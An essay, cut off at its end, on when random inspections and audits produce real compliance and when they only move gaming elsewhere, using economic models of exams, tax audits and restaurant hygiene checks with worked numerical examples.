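# When random checks produce real compliance and when they move gaming elsewhere

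## What random checking is and what it is supposed to achieve

Random checking is a way of supervising work that is too large to examine in full. The checker examines a part that the people doing the work could not predict, rewards or penalises them for the result, and hopes the uncertainty will make them do the rest properly too. The most familiar example is the unseen exam. A three-hour history exam can test only a small part of a year's lessons, but because pupils cannot predict which part, they are safest revising the whole syllabus.

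Suppose a syllabus has ten topics and the exam has one question on each of three. Pupils who know the three topics in advance can get full marks by learning only those, and their marks don't measure what they know of the other seven. If the school instead draws the three topics by lot on the morning of the exam, each topic a pupil skips has a three in ten chance of coming up. A pupil who has learned five topics will on average answer half the questions, so the mark is a fair estimate of how much the pupil knows. Luck still matters, because that pupil has a one in twelve chance of full marks and the same chance of zero. Learning every topic is therefore the safest choice, but a pupil who enjoys a gamble may still learn only half.

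Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher and legal reformer, made this argument in 1830 about tests for selecting civil servants. *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018), an economic study of deliberately vague reward schemes, quotes the passage. Bentham wanted to get the most exertion from learners by "impossibilizing the knowledge" of which part of the field the test would cover, "thence making aptitude of equal necessity in relation to every part". The topics have to be impossible to find out, because if they were only difficult to find out, a few candidates would try to do so instead of studying.

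About 170 years later, Bevan and Hood (2004) applied the idea to English hospitals and credited it to Bentham in *Targets, inspections, and transparency*, a British Medical Journal editorial. The National Health Service was giving its organisations star ratings based on how well they met targets. In the first two years, managers knew the government's priorities but not exactly how the assessment would work. For the third round, a new inspection body published lists of the targets before the ratings came out, and there were calls to publish the full method before each year began. Bevan and Hood compared this to marking every speed camera with its hours of operation and the speed that triggers it. They wanted instead to "introduce more randomness in the assessment of performance, at the expense of transparency". Ederer and colleagues quote this line alongside Bentham's.

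Bevan and Hood's illustration was a Soviet nail factory, which they said was probably apocryphal, that made only enormous nails because its target was in tonnes. A manager who does not know whether the ministry will weigh the nails or count them has a reason to make nails of a sensible size. Bevan and Hood did not want everything to be unpredictable, because an inspection announced in advance can prompt an organisation to examine itself carefully, and managers whose world is too unpredictable may give up on strategy and fall into "fatalistic, lottery playing responses". The editorial reports no trial of the proposal and rests on the analogy with exams. The star ratings ended soon afterwards, with a fifth and final set in July 2005 (Bevan and Hood, 2006, *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?*).

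### A restaurant and its inspectors

Exams make random checking look slightly better than it is, because a pupil who passes honestly has usually learned something. Restaurant hygiene inspections show the difficulties more clearly.

The city wants the restaurant to serve food that doesn't make anyone ill. It can't observe that directly, so its inspectors look at worktops, fridge temperatures and the cleaning log. Each of these is a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for what the checker wants. A *check* is any test, inspection, audit or score whose result affects the reward or penalty of whoever is being checked. Here, a check is a visit or one item on the inspector's list, and failing it can lead to a fine or closure. *Real compliance* means doing what the city wants, including the parts that no check covers, such as keeping raw chicken away from the salad late at night and sending a cook with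 a stomach bug home.

*Gaming* is raising the score, or avoiding the fine, without real compliance. An owner who invents a month of fridge temperatures in one evening is gaming. Ederer and colleagues list several forms, including moving effort towards whatever the scheme rewards and exploiting classification rules to make performance look better than it is. They report that American law schools did the latter to improve their place in a published ranking. Some cut their full-time intake to raise their students' median test score, and some created make-work jobs for their own graduates so that more of them counted as employed. *Displacement* is the movement of gaming to times, places or aspects of the work that no check reaches. For example, a kitchen may be clean on the morning of the visit and greasy by the weekend, or the owner may move the dirty pans to the cellar.

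The *draw* is the random choice of which check happens, to whom, or when. The *support* is the set of all checks that could come up. For example, if inspectors examine ten randomly chosen items from a list of forty on each visit, the support is all forty. Inspections give an owner who can't guess the ten a reason to attend to everything on the list, but no reason to attend to anything else, even if visits are frequent and the draw is fair.

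A long list of possible checks offers less protection than it seems to if the owner can satisfy most of them with the same forged paperwork. Random checks force real compliance only if no cheaper behaviour would pass every check that might be drawn, and if the expected penalty outweighs what the owner gains by preparing for some checks and hoping the others aren't drawn.

### What the city can leave to chance

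The city can randomise when it checks, whom or what it checks, and which criterion it applies. People tend to call all three "random inspection", but they work against different kinds of gaming.

Random timing works against the restaurant owner who scrubs the kitchen the night before an inspection. Bevan and Hood note that inspectors of English care homes already had a statutory duty to visit unannounced, and that the incoming hospital inspectorate had proposed random unannounced visits. Random choice of target matters when there are more restaurants than the inspectors can visit, or more rooms than they can search in an hour. It works against the owner who keeps the front kitchen clean but neglects the cellar. Random choice of criterion applies to cases like the nail factory. In a restaurant, the owner would know that the inspector is coming and which room they will inspect, but not whether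 they will check fridge temperatures, pests or how the staff wash their hands.

Having one of these does not give the city the others. Inspectors who arrive on unpredictable days with the same printed checklist every time will find restaurants where everything on the checklist is in order all year round, which is a real gain, and where the rest of the kitchen may be in any state at all. A varied checklist on a fixed date has the reverse weakness: the owner cleans everything, once. Bevan and Hood also suggested making it hard for managers to find out who would assess them. That probably belongs with the random criterion, since a change of inspector matters to the owner mainly when inspectors care about different things. (It also makes it harder to know whom to bribe.)

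Hood calls this kind of control "contrived randomness", a term that covers more than lotteries. Fourcultures' blog post *Four types of institutional control* quotes his definition, in which an institution controls people by "more or less deliberately making their lives unpredictable in some way".

### Randomness and secrecy

The effect of inspections depends on how much restaurant owners can predict when they decide how to run their kitchens. A random schedule is predictable if the city publishes it in advance. Suppose the city drew next month's restaurants at random and posted the list on its website. This would prevent complaints of favouritism, but the listed restaurants would make sure their kitchens were clean on the day, and the others could relax for a month. Owners can also learn to predict a secret routine if it never changes. If inspectors always come on a Tuesday and start with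 the fridge, owners will work this out by comparing notes.

By this standard, the unseen exam is more often a secret check than a random one. An examiner chooses the questions, and examiners have habits that candidates can learn. The Spectator of 21 May 1859 quoted the commissioners of a competitive examination on cramming, in which a candidate, instead of learning the subject, "speculates on the particular questions which are likely to be put". The hospital ratings that Bevan and Hood cited as a precedent were also secret checks. Managers were not told the method during the first two years, but nothing was drawn at random. This kind of secrecy becomes less effective as people gain experience of the scheme, whereas a fresh random draw is as hard to predict in the tenth year as in the first.

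Whoever keeps a secret can also sell it. According to Tes (2002), in *Exam questions really are a lottery*, Russia planned to combat endemic corruption in 2002 by drawing the questions for its new school-leaving exams from a lottery barrel live on television. Because the draw would take place on the morning of the exam, officials would have no list of chosen questions to leak beforehand.

A checker can also announce everything that might be checked without revealing what will be, as a syllabus does for an exam. Lazear (2004) gives an American example in *Speeding, Tax Fraud, and Teaching to the Test*, an economics paper that treats exams, tax audits and speed patrols as versions of one problem. Over the July 4 weekend of 2004, the California Highway Patrol announced on television news that it was singling out the 250 miles of Interstate 80 between San Francisco and the Nevada line for checks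 on drunk drivers. Drivers learned which road to be careful on and, by implication, which roads were less likely to be checked. Lazear argues that such an announcement can be sensible when patrols are so few that drivers would otherwise risk speeding everywhere, because it at least protects the named stretch. Whether the checker should conceal anything therefore depends on how many checks it can carry out and how heavy the penalty is for failing one.

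### Why effort follows the measure

All of this matters mainly because the proxies may not be good enough on their own. The usual reason to doubt them is Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes the original wording, which says that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". People now commonly use the law in a looser sense, to mean that a metric can be optimized to the point where optimizing it further no longer improves what it is supposed to track, or makes it worse.

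Goodhart's law describes an outcome. One mechanism behind it comes from Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, a paper about a principal, who wants work done, and an agent, who does it and has more than one task. In a simple two-task version, the agent puts effort t₁ into one task and t₂ into the other, at a personal cost C(t₁ + t₂) that depends only on the total. The principal sees a noisy measure of each effort and pays α₁ per measured unit of the first, α₂ per measured unit of the second, and a fixed sum β. To the agent, the arrangement is worth

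α₁t₁ + α₂t₂ + β − C(t₁ + t₂) − a charge for risk.

The extra pay the agent needs for bearing risk grows with the noise in the measures and with the agent's dislike of an uncertain income, but it does not depend on how the agent splits the effort. An extra hour is equally hard for the agent on either task, so the agent spends it on the one that pays more. If the bonus rate on the first task, α₁, is even slightly above the rate on the second, α₂, the second task gets no effort. If nobody can measure the second task, α₂ has to be zero, and any bonus on the first task draws effort away from the second.

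The all-or-nothing result comes from treating hours as fully interchangeable. A cook who tires of polishing worktops would divide the day more evenly. Effort would still shift in the same direction as long as the tasks compete for the same time and attention. Holmstrom and Milgrom describe cases that fit this pattern. Factory workers on piece rates may raise output at the expense of quality, and critics of test-based pay expected teachers to neglect curiosity and creative thinking in favour of whatever the standardised exam covered. Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that the case for rewarding one activity weakens as competing activities become harder to measure. In some conditions the best contract is a flat wage with no bonus, even when part of the work can be measured well.

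A flat wage only helps if the agent will do a decent amount of work without a bonus. The city cannot count on that from an owner who saves money by not cleaning. Random checking is another option, because it gives an otherwise neglected task some chance of being checked. If the inspector might look behind the fridge, the owner gets some reward, on average, for cleaning there. But randomness does not help with a task that no inspector can measure, because the owner gets no reward for it whichever tasks are drawn.

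Holmstrom and Milgrom also allow for activities that affect the measure but that the principal never wanted, such as manipulating accounts. Their footnote on testing describes a ninth-grade teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who in 1989 gave her geography students the answers to questions on the statewide tests of basic skills to improve her own performance rating. She was manipulating the scores, not shifting effort from one kind of teaching to another, and a more random choice of questions would have made no difference once she had the answers.

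The restaurant owner has the same options. Scrubbing the whole kitchen every day is expensive. Keeping only the forty items on the list in order costs less. Keeping up a false log and having the restaurant up the road call when the inspector's car appears may cost even less. The question is whether unpredictable checks lead the owner to clean the kitchen, clean only what inspectors look at, or learn to pass inspections.

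## When compliance is the cheapest way to pass: the economic argument

Economists reduce the restaurant owner's choice to a comparison of costs. Call any way of running the kitchen a behaviour, a. It costs the owner c(a) in money and effort, and it brings an expected penalty P(a). To work out P(a), take each check in the support, multiply the chance that the inspector makes it by the chance that the owner then fails it and by the fine, and add up the results. Real compliance costs C and, to begin with, never brings a penalty. A *risk-neutral* owner, meaning one who cares only about the average outcome and not about how much it varies, will reliably comply only if

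c(a) + P(a) ≥ C for every non-compliant behaviour a.

This is the *cost condition*. It must hold for every shortcut, because one that is cheap and safe enough will undo the scheme, however many others the city has closed off. In an exact tie the owner has no preference, so a careful city would want some margin. Loose versions of the condition sometimes reverse the inequality, so that compliance must cost at least as much as faking, which would give every owner a reason to fake.

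If a shortcut passes every check in the support, its chance of failing is zero, so P(a) is zero. Bigger fines and more frequent visits only multiply that zero, and the condition becomes c(a) ≥ C. For example, if inspectors check fridges only by reading the temperature log, an owner who forges the log well is as safe with fifty visits a year as with one. To get compliance, the city would have to make forgery more expensive, make compliance cheaper, or send inspectors with a thermometer, which adds to the support a check that a forged log can't pass.

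A shortcut that can fail is easier to deter, because a large enough fine will work whenever the chance of discovery is above zero. If inspectors discover the shortcut with probability s and the fine is K, the owner expects to pay sK, and the condition becomes sK ≥ C − c(a), where the right-hand side is what the shortcut saves. An owner who saves £500 a month by leaving the cellar dirty will clean it if inspectors look there one month in ten and the fine is above £5,000, or one month in fifty and the fine is above £25,000.

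### How much checking is enough

Real penalties differ widely in how much checking they require to deter cheating. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) cites two examples. Virginia charges a driver who dodges a toll the toll itself plus a fee of up to $100. If dodging costs nothing and the fee is the full $100, a driver facing a $5 toll should pay it once the chance of discovery passes 5/105, or about 4.8%. China fines unlicensed exporters between five and ten times their illicit turnover. Even if an exporter kept the whole turnover as profit, a 20% chance of discovery would be enough to deter them at the lower rate, and 10% at the higher.

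*Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) derives a similar cost condition for people who face a scoring rule, such as loan applicants. In its worked example, acceptance is worth 1 to an applicant who currently falls short. She can earn a genuine credential for 0.6, inflate her income for 0.3, or misreport her assets for 0.2. If the lender discovers a fake, she loses the loan, worth 1, and pays a penalty of 1, so she ends up 2 worse off than if the fake had succeeded. When the lender detects 5% of fakes, this risk adds 0.1 to the cost of each, and she misreports her assets for a total of 0.3. If the lender detects 40% and nothing else changes, the risk adds 0.8. Inflating her income then costs 1.1 and misreporting her assets costs 1.0, so she earns the credential for 0.6.

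A rate of 40% is more than the lender needs. Faking assets saves the applicant 0.4 compared with the credential, and faking income saves 0.3, so detection rates of 20% and 15% would remove the gain. But the lender has to maintain both rates. If it audits assets at 20% and leaves income at 5%, the applicant inflates her income instead, at a total cost of 0.4.

This is displacement, and it makes audits hard to allocate. An extra audit on one route does not deter an applicant who can use another. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti prove that when applicants have different but overlapping sets of fakes available, and the lender has a fixed number of inspections, finding the best allocation is NP-hard, so no known method stays fast as the number of routes grows. In the model that Das and colleagues use, everyone who lies makes whichever false claim pays best after the expected penalty. The model is meant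 for agencies like the US Social Security Administration, which cannot verify every claim and pays one benefit only to applicants who claim less than $2,000 in countable assets. If such an agency audits one kind of claim more heavily, all the liars may switch to another.

Once audits are frequent enough to deter evasion, more auditing does not make reports more honest. *Optimal hybrid tax enforcement* (2026) models a tax authority with costly audits and finds that the best policy is either to audit a report at the lowest rate that deters evasion or not to audit it at all. Under that policy, all audited reports are truthful and auditors never collect a penalty. The lack of penalties is a sign of success, though it may make the audit budget harder to defend.

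Excess auditing does harm if auditors sometimes accuse the innocent. People who comply then face an expected penalty too, so the right-hand side of the cost condition rises from C to C plus that penalty. In Ebrahimi and Franceschetti's model, auditing more than is needed to stop the gaming only adds false accusations, and with enough excess auditing even qualified people stop applying. Das and colleagues, by contrast, prove that larger penalties can only help, but in their model penalties fall only on people who have lied. The choice between frequent checks and harsh penalties also depends on who is harmed by false accusations. Applicants respond only to the detection rate multiplied by the stakes, so a firm that isn't harmed by its own false accusations prefers rare checks and the harshest penalty allowed. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti find that someone weighing everyone's welfare would check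 more often and punish less.

Deterring fakes doesn't guarantee honest effort. If the credential cost 1.2, more than acceptance is worth, heavy auditing would stop the applicant from faking, but she would give up instead of earning it. Similarly, if a city makes every shortcut unprofitable, some restaurants may close instead of complying.

### Why announcing the test can produce more learning

Lazear's model of exams, patrols and tax audits concerns a pupil whose only shortcut is to skip material. The syllabus has n items and the exam covers m of them. Learning an item takes effort V. Each question the pupil can't answer carries a penalty K, mostly a worse chance of getting into a good college. If the questions are secret and every item is equally likely to come up, skipping an item saves V but adds a penalty of (m/n)K on average. Because this trade-off is the same for every item, the pupil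 learns everything if V is below (m/n)K and nothing if V is above it.

If the teacher announces the m questions, the pupil loses the full K for each one skipped. The pupil therefore learns all m as long as V is below K, and learns nothing else. When V is between (m/n)K and K, the pupil learns m items if the teacher announces the questions and none if the teacher keeps them secret.

Suppose an exam asks about two of ten topics, chosen at random, and learning each topic takes one unit of effort. If the penalty for a missed question is equivalent to 6 units of effort, skipping a topic carries an expected penalty of 1.2, so a pupil who doesn't know the questions in advance learns all ten topics. If the penalty is 4, the expected penalty falls to 0.8 and the pupil learns nothing. Announcing the two questions would then get the pupil to learn those two topics. Secrecy does worse in this case because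 it spreads the same total penalty over ten topics, leaving too little on each to make it worth learning.

Lazear also considers a third policy, which beats the other two in this case. The teacher declares part of the syllabus open to testing and the rest off limits. If the two questions will come from a named list of seven topics, the expected penalty for skipping one of them is about 1.14, so the pupil learns all seven. In general, a list works if it has fewer than mK/V topics, which is eight here.

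In practice, pupils and topics vary, so the switch from learning everything to learning nothing is less abrupt. In one of Lazear's examples, there are 100 items, ten exam questions, a loss of 0.5 for each missed question, and a learning effort of between 0 and 1 per item. If most of the material is hard to learn, his figures imply that pupils learn a quarter of one item on average for a secret exam, against 2.5 items when the teacher announces the questions. If most of it is easy, secrecy works better, with 9.75 items against 7.5. Lazear uses this to explain why primary schools name the ten words for Friday's spelling test, while graduate students may know only the general subject area of an exam. The journal version, *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (Lazear, 2006), recommends more generally that incentives be concentrated when the people concerned find the right action burdensome.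 Lazear illustrates the model with these examples but does not test it on data.

The advice changes if the checker wants money. Suppose a tax authority keeps its audit targets secret and has too few auditors to deter anyone. Taxpayers cheat on every item and pay the fine on the few that auditors examine. If the authority had announced those items, taxpayers would have declared them honestly and paid only the tax, which is less than the fine. Secrecy therefore brings in more revenue. Lazear mentions the suggestion that some very small towns similarly set their speed limits too low to collect fines from visitors.

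Raising the penalty, K, can strengthen a secret exam that deters too little, but Lazear points out that it also gives pupils and teachers more reason to find out what the exam will cover. If they succeed, pupils can go back to learning only the short list of tested material.

### Ten items and a second visit

In Lazear's model, pupils can choose whether to learn, but they can't cheat. To see the effect of faking, consider a restaurant with ten hygiene tasks, each of which costs 1 per round to do properly. In each round, the inspector checks two tasks at random and charges 6 for each failure. Doing everything costs 10, while an owner who does nothing fails both checks and pays 12. Neglecting only some tasks also costs more than doing them all, because each neglected task saves 1 but adds 0.2 × 6 = 1.2 in expected penalties. Neglecting three, for example, brings the expected total to 10.6.

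Suppose the owner could also fake the work in a way that passes every check. Faking costs 8 to set up, perhaps for convincing records and a supplier willing to confirm them, plus 0.4 per task in each round. A single round of faking would cost 12, so the owner cleans instead. But if the inspector will come again, the owner pays the 8 only once, and each later round of faking costs 4.

| Rounds | Comply | Neglect everything | Fake everything |
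|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 20 | 24 | 16 |
| 5 | 50 | 60 | 28 |

An owner who expects one round complies, but an owner who expects two fakes compliance, only because the round is repeated. The inspector makes the same number of checks, draws them in the same way and charges the same penalty in both cases. Raising the penalty to 600 or checking all ten tasks on every visit would make no difference.

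Some chance of detecting the fake would make a difference. Suppose the inspector recognises a faked task with probability d. Two checks per round then cost the faker 12d on average. Over two rounds, compliance is cheaper again if 16 + 24d exceeds 20, so d must be above one in six. Over a very long series of visits, the set-up cost hardly counts and d must be above one half. The size of the penalty matters again here, because with a penalty of 60, d would only have to be just over 5%. The city could also change the checks so thoroughly between visits that the owner has to pay the set-up cost of 8 each time, or use checks that make each fake expensive. Computer scientists have found ways to design such checks.

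Large penalties work only on people who can pay them. If the owner's whole business is worth 9, neglecting everything costs at most 9, while compliance costs 10. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti limit what an applicant can lose, reasoning that bankruptcy or the law will do so. When a lender audits everyone at the same rate, the people with the least to lose are the last to stop faking. Deterring them may cost more than it is worth, so a well-designed scheme can still leave some gaming.

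### Effort that earns the same marks

Much the same problem arises when there are no penalties and people simply want a good score. In *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018) asked which kinds of effort a scoring rule can encourage when the evaluator sees only the results. In their classroom example, a student has a fixed number of hours, and the teacher sees a test mark and a homework mark. Studying raises both marks, cheating raises only the test mark, and copying answers from the internet raises only the homework mark.

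Suppose an hour of studying adds 2 points to each mark, while an hour of cheating adds 3 to the test and an hour of copying adds 3 to the homework. Cheating and copying each raise one mark faster than studying does, but matching an hour of studying on both marks would take 40 minutes of each, or 80 minutes in total. A suitable grading rule can therefore get the student to spend every hour studying. If marks rise in proportion to effort, the test has to count for between a third and two-thirds of the grade. If it counts for 80%, an hour of cheating adds 2.4 points to the final grade, while an hour of studying adds 2.

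Now suppose cheating and copying each add 5 points an hour. The student can match an hour of studying with 24 minutes of each and use the remaining 12 minutes to raise the marks further. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that no *monotone* rule, meaning one that never lowers the score for better marks and always rewards some improvement, can induce any studying in this case, because the student can always score higher by replacing it with cheating and copying. They also prove that if no such swap exists, some weighted sum of the marks will induce the desired effort, so a more complicated rule has no advantage in this respect.

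The impossibility also holds when the teacher draws the rule at random. The swap saves time and lowers no mark, so the student is better off making it under every monotone rule the teacher might draw, and doesn't need to know which one before deciding.

Studying is the better choice at the lower cheating rate because it improves several measures at once, while each fake improves only one. Kleinberg and Raghavan describe a review site that ranks restaurants by both their ratings and their number of visitors. A restaurant can pay for reviews to raise the first or pay people to turn up to raise the second, but better food raises both. In the ten-task kitchen, the economy of scale favors faking, because a single outlay covers all ten tasks.

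Contract theorists have a version of this for work in which luck also affects the results. *Ambiguous Contracts* (2023) gives a standard result that goes back to the economists Hermalin and Katz: no payment scheme can induce an action if some mixture of other actions produces the same spread of results with less effort. If a mixture of two shortcuts imitates honest work in this way, any single scheme leaves at least one of them more attractive than the work. The paper then considers an employer who keeps several schemes in play and a worker who judges each action by the scheme that pays least for it. One scheme can make the first shortcut unattractive and another can do the same for the second, so the mixture no longer prevents the employer from inducing honest work. This advantage of uncertainty about the rule disappears when a single easier action produces exactly the same results as honest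 work, because every scheme then pays the two alike.

A fake may also look better than the real thing. A forged temperature log has no gaps and no bad days. *Simple versus Optimal Contracts* (2018) shows that if better results must always earn at least as much as worse ones, no contract can induce the desired action when a cheaper mixture of other actions produces equal or better results. A city that could reward slightly untidy logs would escape this restriction, but presumably only until people began forging untidy logs.

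Uncertainty can push honest effort in the wrong direction too. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (Efthymiou, Podimata and colleagues, 2025) models people who know how far they fall short of a pass mark but are unsure how the score works. They favour features that they expect to count for a lot and whose effect they can predict, but the evaluator may prefer that they work on others. In one of the paper's examples, on heart disease, a doctor would rather see a patient change diet than take a drug to lower cholesterol. If the patient is surer of what the drug will do to the score, uncertainty makes the drug more attractive.

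### Whether the inspector will come

All these calculations depend on how likely the owner thinks an inspection is. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti assume that people know the audit rates before they act. They note that if hidden audits lead people to underestimate those rates, the audits deter less than announced ones would at the same cost. Owners also revise their estimates, and one who has not seen an inspector for two years may wonder whether the city still inspects.

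Lukyanov (2026), in *Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap*, models this doubt for a firm that deals with an inspector over many periods. A "constrained" inspector has the means to audit only rarely, while a "functioning" one can raise the audit rate by trying harder. The firm can't tell which type it faces, but it sees whether an audit takes place. Each period without an audit makes the firm think it more likely that the inspector is constrained, even if the inspector is functioning and doing everything possible.

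Lukyanov's numerical example shows how quickly the doubt can grow. The constrained inspector audits 2% of the time, and the functioning one audits 80% of the time at full effort. A firm that initially thinks the two equally likely, and assumes full effort, expects an audit with probability 41%. A period without an audit is 4.9 times as likely under the constrained inspector, so after one such period the firm thinks there is an 83% chance that its inspector is constrained and expects an audit with probability 15%. With the example's gains and penalties, a firm that looked only one period ahead would comply only if it thought the probability of an audit was at least 22%.

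A firm that looks further ahead may comply for longer, because in this model a detected violation ends the relationship and all future profit with it. Lukyanov proves that a long enough run of missed audits still leads every firm that isn't committed to compliance to violate, even while every functioning inspector works at full effort, provided the firm hasn't already built up too strong a reputation for honesty. This is the capacity trap. The proof guarantees it after 61 missed audits in a row if the firm values next period's profit at half of this period's, and after 575 if it values it at 90%, but firms might start violating much sooner.

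An audit that finds nothing has the opposite effect, because it is 40 times as likely to come from a functioning inspector at full effort as from a constrained one. After one silent period, it would cut the firm's belief that the inspector is constrained from 83% to about 11%. Audits therefore help to maintain deterrence even when they catch no offenders, but only if firms can see them. A public register that lists only penalties omits clean audits.

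Lukyanov also finds that, for a given average audit rate, firms lose confidence more slowly when the two kinds of inspector audit at more similar rates. If the constrained rate in the example rises from 2% to 12% and the functioning rate falls from 80% to 70%, the firm still begins by expecting an audit with probability 41%. After one period without an audit, however, that probability falls only to 27% instead of 15%, which is enough to keep even the short-sighted firm compliant. A city with money for one improvement might therefore deter more violations by making sure that its weakest inspectors turn up than by adding visits from its best.

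## What happens when the scoring weights are random: a model and its laboratory test

Most of the calculations so far concern an owner who cares only about the average outcome. Many people also dislike uncertainty, and would accept a lower average income if it were steadier. Ederer and colleagues built a model in which a checker uses that dislike to influence what an agent does. The only problem in the model is that the agent finds one task easier than the other and would like to do nothing else. The checker can measure both tasks, and nobody fakes anything.

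### A coin toss between two tasks

Suppose a city pays a restaurant owner a bonus for the measured cleanliness of the kitchen and the storeroom, and wants both rooms reasonably clean. One room is easier for the owner to clean, but only the owner knows which. The owner puts effort e₁ into the easier room and e₂ into the harder one, at a cost of ½(e₁ + λe₂)², where λ is the cost ratio. If λ is 1.2, a unit of effort in the harder room is as tiring as 1.2 units in the easier one.

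If the city pays the same rate for both rooms, the owner cleans only the easier one. If the city knew which room that was, it could pay 1.2 times as much for the harder one, and the owner would then be willing to clean both. If it doesn't know, it might offer a choice of two contracts, one paying more for the kitchen and one paying more for the storeroom. But an owner who finds the kitchen easier will choose the contract that pays more for the kitchen, and spend all day there. The city could add a lump sum to the other contract to attract this owner, but that contract would appeal even more to owners who find the storeroom easier. Ederer and colleagues prove that no menu of fixed contracts, each paying a set rate per unit of measured performance, gets both types of owner to work in both rooms.

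Their alternative is to toss a coin after the owner has done the work. The room that wins the toss earns β per unit of measured cleanliness, and the other earns kβ, where k is below 1. If k is zero, only the winning room pays. The owner knows the rates in advance but not how the coin will land. When the owner works in both rooms, two equations give the efforts:

e₁ + λe₂ = β(1 + k)/(λ + 1)

exp[rβ(1 − k)(e₁ − e₂)] = (λ − k)/(1 − kλ)

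The number r measures how much the owner dislikes risk. An owner with r = 1 would accept about 0.38 for certain instead of an even chance of 1 or nothing, while an owner with r = 0 would require at least 0.5.

The first equation determines total effort, with effort in the harder room given more weight because it is harder. It doesn't contain r, because one more unit of effort in each room brings in β + kβ however the coin lands, so adding effort equally to both carries no risk. The second equation determines the gap in effort between the rooms. The gap shrinks as r or β rises, because an owner who puts more effort into one room then has more to fear from the coin toss.

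Suppose the cost ratio is 1.2, the pay rate and risk aversion are both 1, and a coin flip decides which of the two rooms pays. The equations reduce to e₁ + 1.2e₂ = 1/2.2 and e₁ − e₂ = ln 1.2, so effort is about 0.31 in the easier room and 0.12 in the harder one. A fixed contract with the same expected pay, 0.5 per unit in each room, would produce an effort of 0.50 in the easier room and none in the harder one.

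The owner works in the harder room as insurance. Apart from measurement error, this owner earns 0.31 if the easier room wins and 0.12 if it loses. Moving effort to the harder room lowers income in the first case and raises it in the second. A risk-averse person values extra money more when income is low, and with a gap of ln 1.2 between the two incomes, values it exactly 1.2 times as much. That just covers the extra cost of cleaning the harder room, so the owner moves no more effort there.

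An owner who minds risk less buys less insurance, and below a certain point buys none.

| Risk aversion, r | Effort in the easier room | Effort in the harder room |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.45 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.26 | 0.17 |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.19 |

The switch comes at a risk aversion of about 0.40. Below that, the owner puts all effort back into the easier room, and the city has made the owner's income less certain for no benefit. If the pay rate doubles to 2, the threshold falls to 0.10, and the owner with r = 1 now puts efforts of 0.46 and 0.37 into the two rooms. The threshold rises when the owner prefers one room more strongly. At a cost ratio of 2 and a pay rate of 1, the owner needs a risk aversion above 2.08 to put any effort into the harder room.

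The two pay rates also have to differ enough. If the losing room earns 90% of what the winning room does, the harder room pays at most 1.11 times as much as the easier one, even when it wins. That can't cover a cost ratio of 1.2, so no amount of risk aversion will get the owner into the harder room. In general, the cost ratio k has to be below 1/λ.

Random weights do best when the owner's preference is slight. With a cost ratio of 1.01, equal fixed rates still send all the effort to the easier room, because even a 1% difference in cost is enough to make it the better choice. Choosing the weights by coin flip produces effort of about 0.25 in one room and 0.24 in the other.

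These results concern only how the owner divides honest effort between two measured tasks. If a trick raised both measures at once with little effort, the owner would earn the same income whichever way the coin landed, so the toss would give the owner no reason to drop the trick.

### Why a risk-neutral agent ignores the draw

The first row of the table matches the outcome under the fixed contract because a risk-neutral owner considers only expected pay. When a coin flip decides which room earns 1 per unit and which earns nothing, expected pay is ½e₁ + ½e₂, the same as under a fixed contract that pays 0.5 per unit for each room.

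The same holds for any number of criteria and any odds. Suppose a checker draws a set of weights w₁, w₂ and so on, with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, and scores the work x by adding up the weighted measures. The expected score is

p₁(w₁·x) + p₂(w₂·x) + … = (p₁w₁ + p₂w₂ + …)·x,

which is the score under the average weights. A risk-neutral agent therefore treats a random mixture of linear scores as one fixed linear score, and any behaviour that games the average also games the mixture. AI training that maximizes expected reward is risk-neutral in this sense.

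The draw may still be worthwhile because it saves the checker work. Lazear's risk-neutral pupil, who learns either everything or nothing for a secret exam, would behave the same way if the teacher tested every topic and scaled down the penalty for each. Testing every topic takes longer, but the pupil responds to the average penalty on each topic in both cases, and uncertainty about the questions doesn't increase it.

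Even a risk-averse owner can come close to this indifference if the city splits the bonus over many draws. Suppose the owner settles on a cleaning routine for the year, and the city tosses the coin twice, with each toss deciding half the bonus. Because good and bad luck now partly cancel, the efforts in the worked example move from 0.31 and 0.12 to about 0.41 and 0.04. With three tosses, each deciding a third of the bonus, the owner stops cleaning the harder room. A city that wants to exploit risk aversion should therefore let a lot depend on a single draw, although most people would probably consider that unfair.

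### Pass marks and yes-or-no decisions

The average of linear scores is also linear, so it lets an owner make up for a filthy storeroom with an immaculate kitchen. A pass mark for each room prevents this. Suppose the city sets a standard of 0.25 for each room, inspects one room at random and charges a penalty of 1 if that room falls short. Bringing both rooms up to standard costs the owner 0.15, while doing only the easier one costs 0.03 plus an expected penalty of 0.5. A risk-neutral owner will do both, as they would for any penalty above 0.24. A heavy penalty for failing any one check can therefore work on someone who is risk-neutral.

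The pass mark produces this result. A city that inspected both rooms and charged 0.5 for each failure would give the owner the same incentives, so the draw only halves the number of rooms to inspect.

Pass-or-fail results can also weaken a random scheme. Ederer and colleagues point to an earlier two-task model by the economists MacDonald and Marx, in which each task either succeeds or fails and effort only improves the odds. In that model, randomly choosing which success to reward more would not lead even a risk-averse agent to balance the tasks. To see why, suppose a coin flip picks the only task that pays. The agent's chance of a bonus is then the average of the two chances of success. Raising either chance by a percentage point is worth the same, so the agent raises whichever takes less effort. A pass mark therefore helps when the agent can be sure of meeting it, but much less when passing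 is largely luck.

Randomness can also help when the checker has to say yes or no. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (Braverman and Garg, 2020) studies people who can change, at a cost, the one feature a checker sees, without becoming better qualified. The checker publishes the probability of acceptance for each value of the feature. People are risk-neutral, so they change theirs only if the gain in probability exceeds the cost.

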